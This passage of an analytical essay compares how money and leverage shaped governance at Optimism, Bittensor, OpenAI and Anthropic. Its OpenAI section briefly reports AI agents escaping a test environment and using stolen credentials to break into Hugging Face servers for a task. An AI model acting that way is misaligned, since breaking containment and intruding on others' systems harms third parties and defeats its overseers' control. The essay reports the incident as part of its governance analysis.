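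Removing the House is stronger evidence of drift than the pause in Retro Funding. The House was a safeguard against capture by token holders, and without it they were the only voters left. But the payers did not force its removal, and they lost their formal votes along with the other House members.

### The vote cap on Base

Base had joined the Superchain in 2023 on terms that anticipated the danger of a dominant payer. Optimism Foundation's *Welcoming Base to Optimism Governance* lists three commitments:

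- Base would contribute 2.5 per cent of its transaction revenue or 15 per cent of its profit after the cost of recording data on Ethereum, whichever was higher.
- In return, it could earn about 118 million OP over six years, as long as it stayed in the Superchain.
- It would never use the tokens from this grant to cast more than 9 per cent of all the votes available.

Suppose Base collected $100 million in fees and paid $40 million to record its data. It would owe 15 per cent of the remaining $60 million, or $9 million, because that is more than 2.5 per cent of its revenue.

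The cap would have significantly restricted Base's voting power. About 115.6 million OP could be used to vote in May 2025, so the cap would have limited Base to about 10.4 million votes from its grant, which could eventually exceed that total. But the cap did not cover OP that Base acquired elsewhere, and a delegate commenting on *Welcoming Base to Optimism Governance* asked whether any code would enforce it or whether Optimism was relying on Base's word.

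Base's votes mattered less than its ability to leave. danelund.eth (2026), in *Base, the Superchain, and Governance*, put Base's 2025 contribution at about 3,765 ether, more than 70 per cent of all revenue-share payments. That is 64 per cent of the 5,868 ether that the Foundation reported for the whole Superchain over roughly the same period. By either measure, most of the income depended on Base, which stopped sharing revenue when it moved to its own software.

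Base's main penalty for leaving Optimism was losing the OP tokens it had not yet earned. On the schedule published in 2023, about 63 million OP remained in February 2026. At the exchange rate of late 2025, roughly 11,000 OP to one ether, they were worth about 5,700 ether, or a year and a half of Base's contributions. At the rate Optimism had used in mid-2025, they would have been worth about 13,700 ether, so the penalty had lost more than half its value as OP fell. A reward paid in an organisation's own token is a poor way to keep a large payer, because its value falls when the organisation is in trouble.

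Money may not have been the main reason for the move. Base said it wanted to release software faster and depend less on others. It also remained an OP Enterprise customer, so leaving did not save it the full amount it used to contribute. But the Foundation acknowledged that Base's continued membership "was never a given", and danelund.eth pointed out that the 2023 public announcements had not mentioned any terms for leaving.

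When Optimism designed the contributors' seats, it cited the work of the economist Albert Hirschman. He wrote that members disappointed by an organisation can use their voice, by complaining or voting, or they can exit. A vote cap limits voice but not exit, so a payer that supplies most of the income and can easily leave may hardly need its votes. Visa instead limited exit by penalising large banks for moving their debit cards to another network, which kept their money in but also restricted competition.

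Optimism would have needed a binding notice period, an exit fee or more varied income to keep Base's contribution. The first two might have discouraged Base from joining. Without Base, and with other contributions at their 2025 level, half of the Superchain's revenue would be about 1,050 ether a year, down from 2,934.

The 9 per cent cap still applies to Base, but Base's financial relationship with Optimism now rests on an agreement it negotiated with the Foundation. Payments from OP Enterprise customers go to the Foundation and fall outside the buyback plan. A large customer can negotiate those terms in private, where neither a vote cap nor equal votes in a second chamber would limit its influence. There is no evidence that Base used that leverage to end Retro Funding, which the Foundation had stopped six weeks before Base's announcement.

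### Who controls the money now

In June the Foundation said it would propose taking over management of Optimism's ether and OP. Its *Sequencer ETH Management*, put to a vote in July, lets it manage about 19,300 ether for 12 months, after which it needs another vote. The Foundation may use certain options contracts to earn extra income on up to two-thirds of the ether, but it may not borrow to increase its bets. L2BEAT voted in favour and cited these limits.

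The August vote gave the Foundation much more freedom. The 546.9 million OP, worth about $50 million, had been reserved for airdrops, free distributions of tokens to users, who no longer had a chamber in which to object. The Foundation will now spend it on business partnerships and on attracting activity to Optimism's main chain. It argued that publishing the terms of each deal would weaken its negotiating position, and promised to report total spending and results once a year. L2BEAT opposed the proposal because the Foundation's authority was so open-ended and nobody had reviewed whether earlier partnership spending had worked.

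One voter, the software team Test in Prod, decided the result. It cast 8.486 million votes in favour with 17 minutes left, Le (2026) reported in *Optimism Approves 546.9M OP Shift From Future Airdrops*. Without them, support would have been 46.5 per cent, short of the 51 per cent required. According to The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve After Late Deciding Vote*, the team says Optimism pays for all its work. Test in Prod argued publicly that Optimism needed a "war chest" to win business customers, and there is no evidence that the Foundation told it how to vote. Still, a supplier that depended on Optimism for its income decided how much money the Foundation would control.

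The Security Council carries out upgrades and responds to emergencies. In November token holders voted on whether its lead should propose its members, subject to a Token House veto. Agora recorded 10.21 million votes in favour and 4.58 million against. Token holders can also still remove the Foundation's directors, which is now their strongest formal check on how the Foundation spends the money.

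## Bittensor, an AI network in which stake carries power

Bittensor, a network for AI work, pays contributors in a token that also carries influence, so those who earn more can gain more power. Optimism, by contrast, gave each large contributor of revenue a single vote. Bittensor's token, TAO, launched in January 2021 and has a maximum supply of 21 million. In March 2026, one TAO traded at about $345 and the network was issuing roughly $1.2 million worth a day, according to Maymin's *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

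In a presentation for investors and partners, Bittensor (2023) compared OpenAI with AOL, which sold access to the internet in the 1990s, and accused it of "aiming to monopolize control of a transformative technology". Bittensor promised a network that anyone could join, where models from many owners would compete. The Opentensor Foundation, which oversaw development, said it would "slowly release control of the protocol" as the network matured. It is therefore fair to test for drift by checking whether the foundation has been handing over control.

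### How stake earns more stake

By March 2026, Bittensor consisted of 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text or images. Miners do the work, validators score it, and the subnet's owner writes the rules. Until October 2026, 41 per cent of a subnet's newly issued tokens went to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the owner. Owners can now choose the split, but they can take at most 33 per cent for themselves and must leave at least 33 per cent for miners.

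Validators need stake, meaning tokens that they or their supporters commit to the network. A validator's share of the rewards rises with its stake, although it earns less if its scores diverge from everyone else's. Stake also determines which scores count, because the software caps each miner's score at the highest level backed by validators who together hold at least half of the stake. Anyone with more than half can therefore set the cap alone.

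Suppose a subnet's validators have staked 100,000 tokens, 40,000 of which belong to one large validator. Each round they share 10,000 new tokens in proportion to stake, so the large validator gets 4,000. If everyone stakes their rewards, the large validator's share stays at 40 per cent. But if the others sell theirs, perhaps to pay for computers, it has 44,000 of the 104,000 staked tokens after one round, or 42 per cent. After five rounds it has 51 per cent and sets the ceiling on every miner's score.

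The loop therefore favours people who can afford not to sell. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, writes that validators and miners often put their rewards back into the same subnet. A similar loop exists between subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide how much new TAO each subnet received. In February 2025 Bittensor gave every subnet its own tradable token, called alpha, and began sending more TAO to subnets that attracted more money. Anyone can also gain power by buying the tokens instead of working for them.

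### Two years of wallet records

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how unequal the network had become. Both work at FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI. They collected 6.66 million daily records, covering 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The records include each wallet's stake, rewards and "trust" score, which is based on agreement among validators.

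In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake and received about 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of the stake.

The 90 per cent figure exaggerates inequality among validators, who score the work, because it includes miners, who do not need a large stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. A wallet, like an address in a DAO, also does not necessarily represent one person. The loop does not always end with one dominant holder. Stake was less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more wallets, which suggests that the arrival of newcomers can outweigh the advantage of starting early.

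Validators' rewards correlated with their stake at 0.80 to 0.95, as the reward formula would imply. Miners' rewards correlated at 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with trust. Lui and Sun conclude that stake determines miners' pay more than quality does. But the formula they set out does not include a miner's own stake, so the correlation may largely arise because successful miners accumulate tokens. Trust is also a doubtful measure of quality, because validators can agree on a bad score.

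Lui and Sun tested several remedies on the same data. They preferred capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile. This raised the proportion of wallets needed for a majority from 1 or 2 per cent to about 20 per cent, but the test did not account for large holders splitting their stake among many wallets, which would defeat the cap. Softer formulas that gradually shrank large stakes made a majority only two or three times harder to assemble. Basing miners' pay on trust made it follow trust much more closely but nearly removed its link with stake.

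Bittensor does not appear to have adopted any of these remedies. *Releases* lists no stake cap among the upgrades from July to October 2026, and one planned option would even base miners' rewards on the validator with the most stake. The study's data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so stake may now be more or less concentrated than it was in the study.

### Who can change the rules

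A large stake brings influence over rewards, but much less over the network's code. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, in December 2024 only the Triumvirate, a group of Opentensor Foundation employees, could propose changes. A majority of the Senate, drawn from the validators with the most stake, had to approve each change, and a member of the Triumvirate then had to close the vote. The Senate had 12 members, according to Learn Bittensor. The largest stakeholders could therefore block a change, but ordinary holders could only choose which validators to support.

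By mid-2026 the stakeholders had lost even that veto. The current version of Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is no on-chain voting and that the network's code no longer includes the Senate. The Triumvirate holds three foundation keys, and any two can approve an upgrade. Bittensor's *Release process* confirms that an upgrade cannot reach the main network until the Triumvirate signs it.

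The Senate was a weak safeguard because it represented only the biggest stakes and could not make proposals. But removing it before a replacement was ready took the network further from community ownership. The removal is the clearest evidence of drift at Bittensor, and it came from a change in the rules, not from a vote by the largest earners.

### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three subnets and created Covenant-72B, a language model that more than 70 independent contributors trained on ordinary hardware. Unchained described the training run as the largest decentralised one of its kind and credited it with a 90 per cent rise in TAO's price in March 2026. On 9 April Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor.

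Dare said Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending its subnets' income, stopping it from moderating its own chat channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens during disputes. TAO fell 15 per cent within two hours of the announcement.

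The next day, Steeves denied having the power to suspend a subnet's income. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running. He put the sales at less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he called honest criticism, but said he had never removed Dare as a moderator. He said he did not understand the complaint about infrastructure, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

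The two accounts of Covenant's income may conflict less than they seem to. At the time, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much money was flowing into it, averaged over several weeks. Any holder could reduce that share by selling, and a founder with large holdings could reduce it more than most people could, without needing special powers. Blockchain records should show how much Steeves sold and when, but not his reasons for selling.

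On the day Covenant left, a website called Tao Papers published documents that it attributed to whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other two keyholders had added their signatures within minutes. If accurate, this shows that he led the upgrades, but it does not prove that he controlled the other signers, who could have reviewed the code beforehand. Bittensor's own documents establish that the foundation's keyholders controlled upgrades, but not that Steeves could act alone.

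Covenant faced accusations too. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction*, which strongly supports Bittensor, alleged that Covenant's founder had sold subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, or about $11 million, and left. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*, Steeves pointed out that an owner could leave a subnet and still collect 18 per cent of its new tokens.

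### Giving subnets to whoever locks up the most tokens

Within hours of Covenant's announcement, Steeves proposed tying ownership of a subnet to tokens locked up for a long time. He said Dare had worked on the idea before leaving the Opentensor Foundation, and called his own failure to introduce it sooner his "real error", according to Index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token*. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) explains that locks began in May 2026 and that subnet ownership began to depend on them in July.

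The system gives each candidate a score called conviction, based on the tokens that people have locked in its support. For a permanent lock of m tokens, the score after t days is roughly

m × (1 − e^(−t/43))

so it reaches 63 per cent of m after 43 days. Tokens locked in support of the current owner count in full immediately. Once a subnet is a year old, a challenger can take it over by beating the owner's score and exceeding 18 per cent of the subnet's eligible tokens, which exclude those that the network owns or has destroyed.

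In an example from Bittensor, 6 million tokens are eligible, so the threshold is 1.08 million. A challenger who locked 1.2 million would pass it after about 99 days. The owner, with 250,000 locked, could prevent the takeover by locking about 950,000 more before then.

The threshold was originally 10 per cent, and everyone's locks counted towards it, including the owner's. In August an accounting change accidentally made takeovers cheaper, so Bittensor raised the threshold. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) estimated the cost of taking over each of the 88 subnets old enough for a takeover. The median cost rose from 1,765 TAO to 3,915 TAO, or about $1.35 million at March's price. The owner was ahead on all 88 subnets, and on 21 of them a challenger could not buy enough tokens from the subnet's trading pool at any price.

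Time-locked stake is a promising safeguard against owners who abandon their subnets, but nobody had come close to using it by August. It would not have stopped Dare from selling tokens he had not locked, though investors could have seen that he had not committed to staying. It does little to restrain a rich owner, because the subnet goes to whoever can lock up the most. Owners can also lock the new tokens they receive every day, so the rule strengthens the feedback loop between earnings and power. It gives nobody a say over the Triumvirate, which was Dare's main complaint.

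### The handover has not happened

In May 2026 Steeves set out a plan for the network to start governing itself that summer and for the foundation eventually to dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. A 19 June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* gave 24 June as the start date. But Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, still described the new system as unreleased, and the list of upgrades up to October includes no transfer of authority.

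Even if the new system starts, it would leave the Triumvirate with a great deal of power. Only an approved group of up to 20 people could submit proposals, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would have to agree before anyone else voted. Up to 32 reviewers would then have no more than two days to object. Half of them would be the largest stakeholders, and half would be the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51 per cent voted against it, which means 17 votes when all 32 seats are filled, so neither group could stop a proposal alone. The Triumvirate would also have to approve the replacement of any of its members.

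Three years after the foundation promised to release control gradually, stakeholders have less formal power over upgrades than they had in 2024. The foundation never set a deadline, though, and there are practical reasons to let a few people control upgrades. Bittensor released more than a dozen between July and October 2026, and a slower process might have left the network open to the cheaper takeovers for longer.

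Bittensor is mainly a case of founders keeping control despite a token system. Earnings turn into power inside the subnets, but the biggest earners could not rewrite the network's rules, and Covenant complained about this when it left. If large stakeholders had captured Bittensor, they would probably have kept the Senate, where they held every seat. Giving stakeholders control of upgrades would not necessarily spread power widely, though. If stake remains as concentrated as Lui and Sun found, a few wealthy holders could take the founders' place.

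## OpenAI, where investors and staff had leverage without formal control

OpenAI has never given its customers votes. Investors, staff who own a stake in its profits, and Microsoft, which supplies its computing power, have financial influence over it, but none of them has had the right to appoint its directors. Bittensor's founders held formal control and kept it. OpenAI's directors also held formal control, but when they used it in 2023, the people they depended on forced them to back down.

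### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its stated purpose, according to the certificate of incorporation quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, was to fund AI research and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A charity has no shareholders, so the directors owed their duties to its purpose. Typically only the directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties.

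In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. Any profit above the cap would go to the OpenAI charity. OpenAI advised investors to treat their money as close to a donation. It also reserved the rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of the charity and humanity, not investors. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Staff moved from the charity to the new business and received equity in it.

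In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the charity became the OpenAI Foundation.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | Who holds equity | Limit on returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 2015 | The charity's own board | Nobody | No profits to share out |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The charity's board controls the business | Investors and staff | Up to 100 times the investment |
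| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Foundation 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27, other investors and current and former staff 47 | None |

The holdings come from OpenAI's *Our structure* and date from the day the change took effect. They are probably smaller now, because each later sale of new shares lowers the percentages. Before the change, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49 per cent of the profits, according to The Decoder. The restructuring could not easily go ahead until Microsoft agreed to new terms, which it did provisionally in September 2025. Microsoft therefore had a large say in the company's constitution, even though it was a supplier with no votes.

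### The board dismisses Altman and loses

The charity's board had strong formal powers in November 2023. It answered to no shareholders and had no duty to make money, so it could dismiss the chief executive if it thought the mission required it. It used that authority to dismiss Sam Altman. One director later said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

Large numbers of staff threatened to resign and go to Microsoft, which promised jobs to all of them and was central to negotiating Altman's return. The staff's threat and Microsoft's offer strengthened each other, because researchers can leave far more easily if a company with enough computers has offered to hire them together. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. If the board had held out, it might have kept legal control of a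 company with few researchers left.

Altman returned within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board and only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Their replacements came mostly from senior posts in government and the technology industry. This is close to the change of board described in the second test for drift. Nobody with a financial stake elected the new directors, but directors concerned with safety lost their seats because they had defied people with such a stake.

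### Were the staff protecting their shares?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses these events to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. Both companies took power away from shareholders, whom they expected to push for profit. But a start-up short of cash has to pay for scarce skills and computing power partly in equity. The staff and suppliers who receive it become "superstakeholders", who want much the same things as shareholders but can also halt the company.

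Equity also makes employees more willing to accept risk. Someone paid only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their job if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Owning shares means they gain a great deal from success. AI researchers have less to fear from failure than most employees, because other companies are keen to hire them.

The events of 2023 strongly support the claim that investors and staff had leverage over OpenAI without formal control. Staff and a supplier had no votes, yet they reversed a decision that the board was entitled to make.

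The evidence for the claim about motive is circumstantial. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of deals that would have let staff sell shares, and some considered valuing their OpenAI equity at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, staff sold shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost three times the previous year's figure. Staff plainly had a lot to lose, but they may also have been loyal to Altman, angry about his abrupt dismissal, or convinced that the company's collapse would not help the mission. The chapter presents its account as speculation. Comparing staff who had large holdings with recent recruits who had almost none would help to separate these motives.

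The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on meeting safety targets. It also considers bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either kind of debt would raise cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them equity. But safety is hard to measure, and share awards usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Few investors would buy debt on these terms. None of these ideas would make OpenAI less reliant on a single supplier of computing power.

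### What the foundation got in exchange for the profit cap

OpenAI defends the 2025 change by arguing that its mission needs more capital than donations or capped returns can attract. When it announced the planned stake, it said the new structure would let it raise that capital while the charity's resources grew with the business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and called the foundation one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever.

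Whether the foundation made a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a company and receive all profits up to 100 times that amount, with the rest going to a charity. If total profits reach $110 billion, the charity gets $10 billion, whereas a 26 per cent share would give it $28.6 billion. But if profits reach $1 trillion, the charity gets $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the share. The charity receives the same amount under both arrangements when profits are about $135 billion.

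The actual cap was so generous to investors that, at the maximum multiple, Microsoft's $13 billion alone could have earned $1.3 trillion before the foundation received any excess. The foundation is therefore better off with shares in most scenarios. But it gave up its claim on the extraordinary profits that AGI might bring, the scenario the cap was designed for. A warrant restores part of that claim by entitling the foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

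Removing the cap clearly changed OpenAI's rules, and it is better evidence than the events of 2023 that money influenced the structure. By OpenAI's own account, it removed the cap because investors would not supply enough capital with it in place. They needed no votes to get this change, since they could invest elsewhere. Competition explains part of it too, because a laboratory content to fall behind would have needed far less money. People who think the mission requires OpenAI to be among the leaders will see the new structure as a means to the mission, while those who think its growth sped up a dangerous race will see the need for capital as the drift itself.

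The wording of the mission has also changed. OpenAI now states its mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which omits the certificate's promise to seek to open source technology. The new wording is broader and commits OpenAI to less. Dropping the promise may still have been prudent, because publishing the most capable models could be dangerous.

The foundation's spending has only begun to grow. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means limiting AI's risks through work on biosecurity, children's use of AI, independent testing of models and other areas. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including money for jobs and community programmes. That is less than 1 per cent of the value of its shares. These grants are new money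 for public purposes, but they are weak evidence of the company's own priorities. The share of OpenAI's staff and computing power that goes to safety would be a better guide, because a foundation can give away more each year while the company it controls spends less on safety.

### The terms that Delaware and California set

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control after she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed it to. Taylor also credits the discussions with the attorneys general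 for several changes. This is good evidence that state supervision of charities can stop a conversion that an organisation's own board was willing to make. British building societies lacked this protection because their regulator could not consider whether a deal was a good one.

Both states then attached conditions. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets them out in most detail:

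- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or issue other shares that carry votes for directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
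- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can demand changes or halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

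These terms are much stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations. A public official can take OpenAI to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without that official's consent.

The weakest point is that the foundation's control lasts only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up. The foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or mission. He can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense, but the agreement doesn't let him veto it, so he would have to rely on his general powers over charities to stop it.

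### Nine people on both boards

When the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026 two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's board (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee but not the company's board. His appointment met the states' demand for a second director who serves only the foundation, about six weeks before the deadline.

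The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, counts two such directors out of eleven. It argues that the other nine cannot put the charity first while also seeking a higher valuation for the business. Those nine must take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to each board.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the events of November 2023 partly support that defence. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that the old board misjudged the reaction to Altman's dismissal partly because it was remote from the staff and the business. Directors who sit on both boards should know the company better, but they are also less likely to defy it, which is part of the reason the overlap reduces the risk of another failed confrontation.

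The foundation's own financial interest is worth watching. Under the cap, the foundation gained only once investors had done extremely well, but it now gains whenever the share price rises. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety matters is even more important because the foundation is itself a large shareholder.

### Have the foundation's powers made a difference?

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman supports his argument more than it weakens it, because the board tried once to impose its judgement and could not make the decision last.

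The states' conditions may have had some effect, because the foundation needed a second director who served only on its own board, and Christiano became that director. He writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only uncritical members would probably not have picked him. On their site, the critics call the timing a public relations move, made while OpenAI was under attack over safety. Both can be true, and his influence will depend on how the rest of the committee votes.

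If the committee held back a model at a significant loss to the company, that would be far better evidence. Outsiders might not learn of such a decision, because the California agreement requires an annual report on the mission but does not require the committee to publish its decisions. Christiano himself asks the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

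In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did this to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Letting outsiders examine such an embarrassing failure counts in OpenAI's favour.

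In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

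Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter warns that the way the company communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

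Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has good reason to protect secrets even from evaluators it has invited in, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to remove awkward employees. If the researchers are right, OpenAI put its own interests first in this decision. The California agreement does not protect staff who speak to outside evaluators, so the safety committee could lose some of its best sources of information without any breach of the agreement.

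Employees had enormous leverage in 2023, when they acted together in support of the chief executive, but the three researchers in this episode, who were in a dispute with management, had very little. Staff are therefore an unreliable safeguard for the mission, even if many of them believe in it.

### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed share listing

Elon Musk, an early donor who now owns a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. Fortune (2026) reported that a jury in Oakland rejected his claims in May 2026 after two hours of deliberation, finding that he had sued after the three-year time limit. The judge agreed, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

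The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to the Daily Journal, Musk had argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 made OpenAI remove its profit cap. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, however, dates the cap's removal to the 2025 restructuring. The verdict leaves the attorneys general best placed to hold OpenAI to its purpose, because a donor who waits to see how a gradual change turns out may be too late to sue.

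OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that by September Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the listing in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected.

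A listing would not by itself give the new shareholders control of OpenAI. Hart and Zingales worried that a bidder could buy up a listed company and drop its social commitments, but a bidder who bought every ordinary share in OpenAI would still need the foundation's consent to replace the board. The share price would, however, set the value of the staff's equity and the cost of raising more capital, and a fall would shrink the foundation's endowment.

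## Anthropic, which separates board elections from share ownership

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company it controls, so it gains whenever the share price rises. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, tried to avoid that conflict. Investors and customers supply its money, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. The trust holds a single share, which it cannot sell and which pays nothing.

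Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day.

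### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell the shares, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and each serves a one-year term.

Four of the five seats were filled in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) covered in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

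The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It also advises the company, which must notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

According to Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, shareholders elect another three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control (Ortutay, 2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with choosing four of the seven, but that majority depends on a director whom the founders could probably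 veto.

### The founders' share

Anthropic has five classes of share, and only Class A is for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
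| T (one share) | The trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent on most matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share lets the founders win almost any ordinary shareholder vote, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more Class A shares does not weaken its voting power. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the founders' holdings together make up roughly 10 per cent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that holding, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the equity and the same 50.1 per cent of the votes.

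Two conditions limit this power. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60 per cent of Class A votes would also get 60 per cent of the founders' votes. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then have the deciding vote on three directors, and Mowshowitz expects that the trust would run Anthropic.

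### Who would win three disputes

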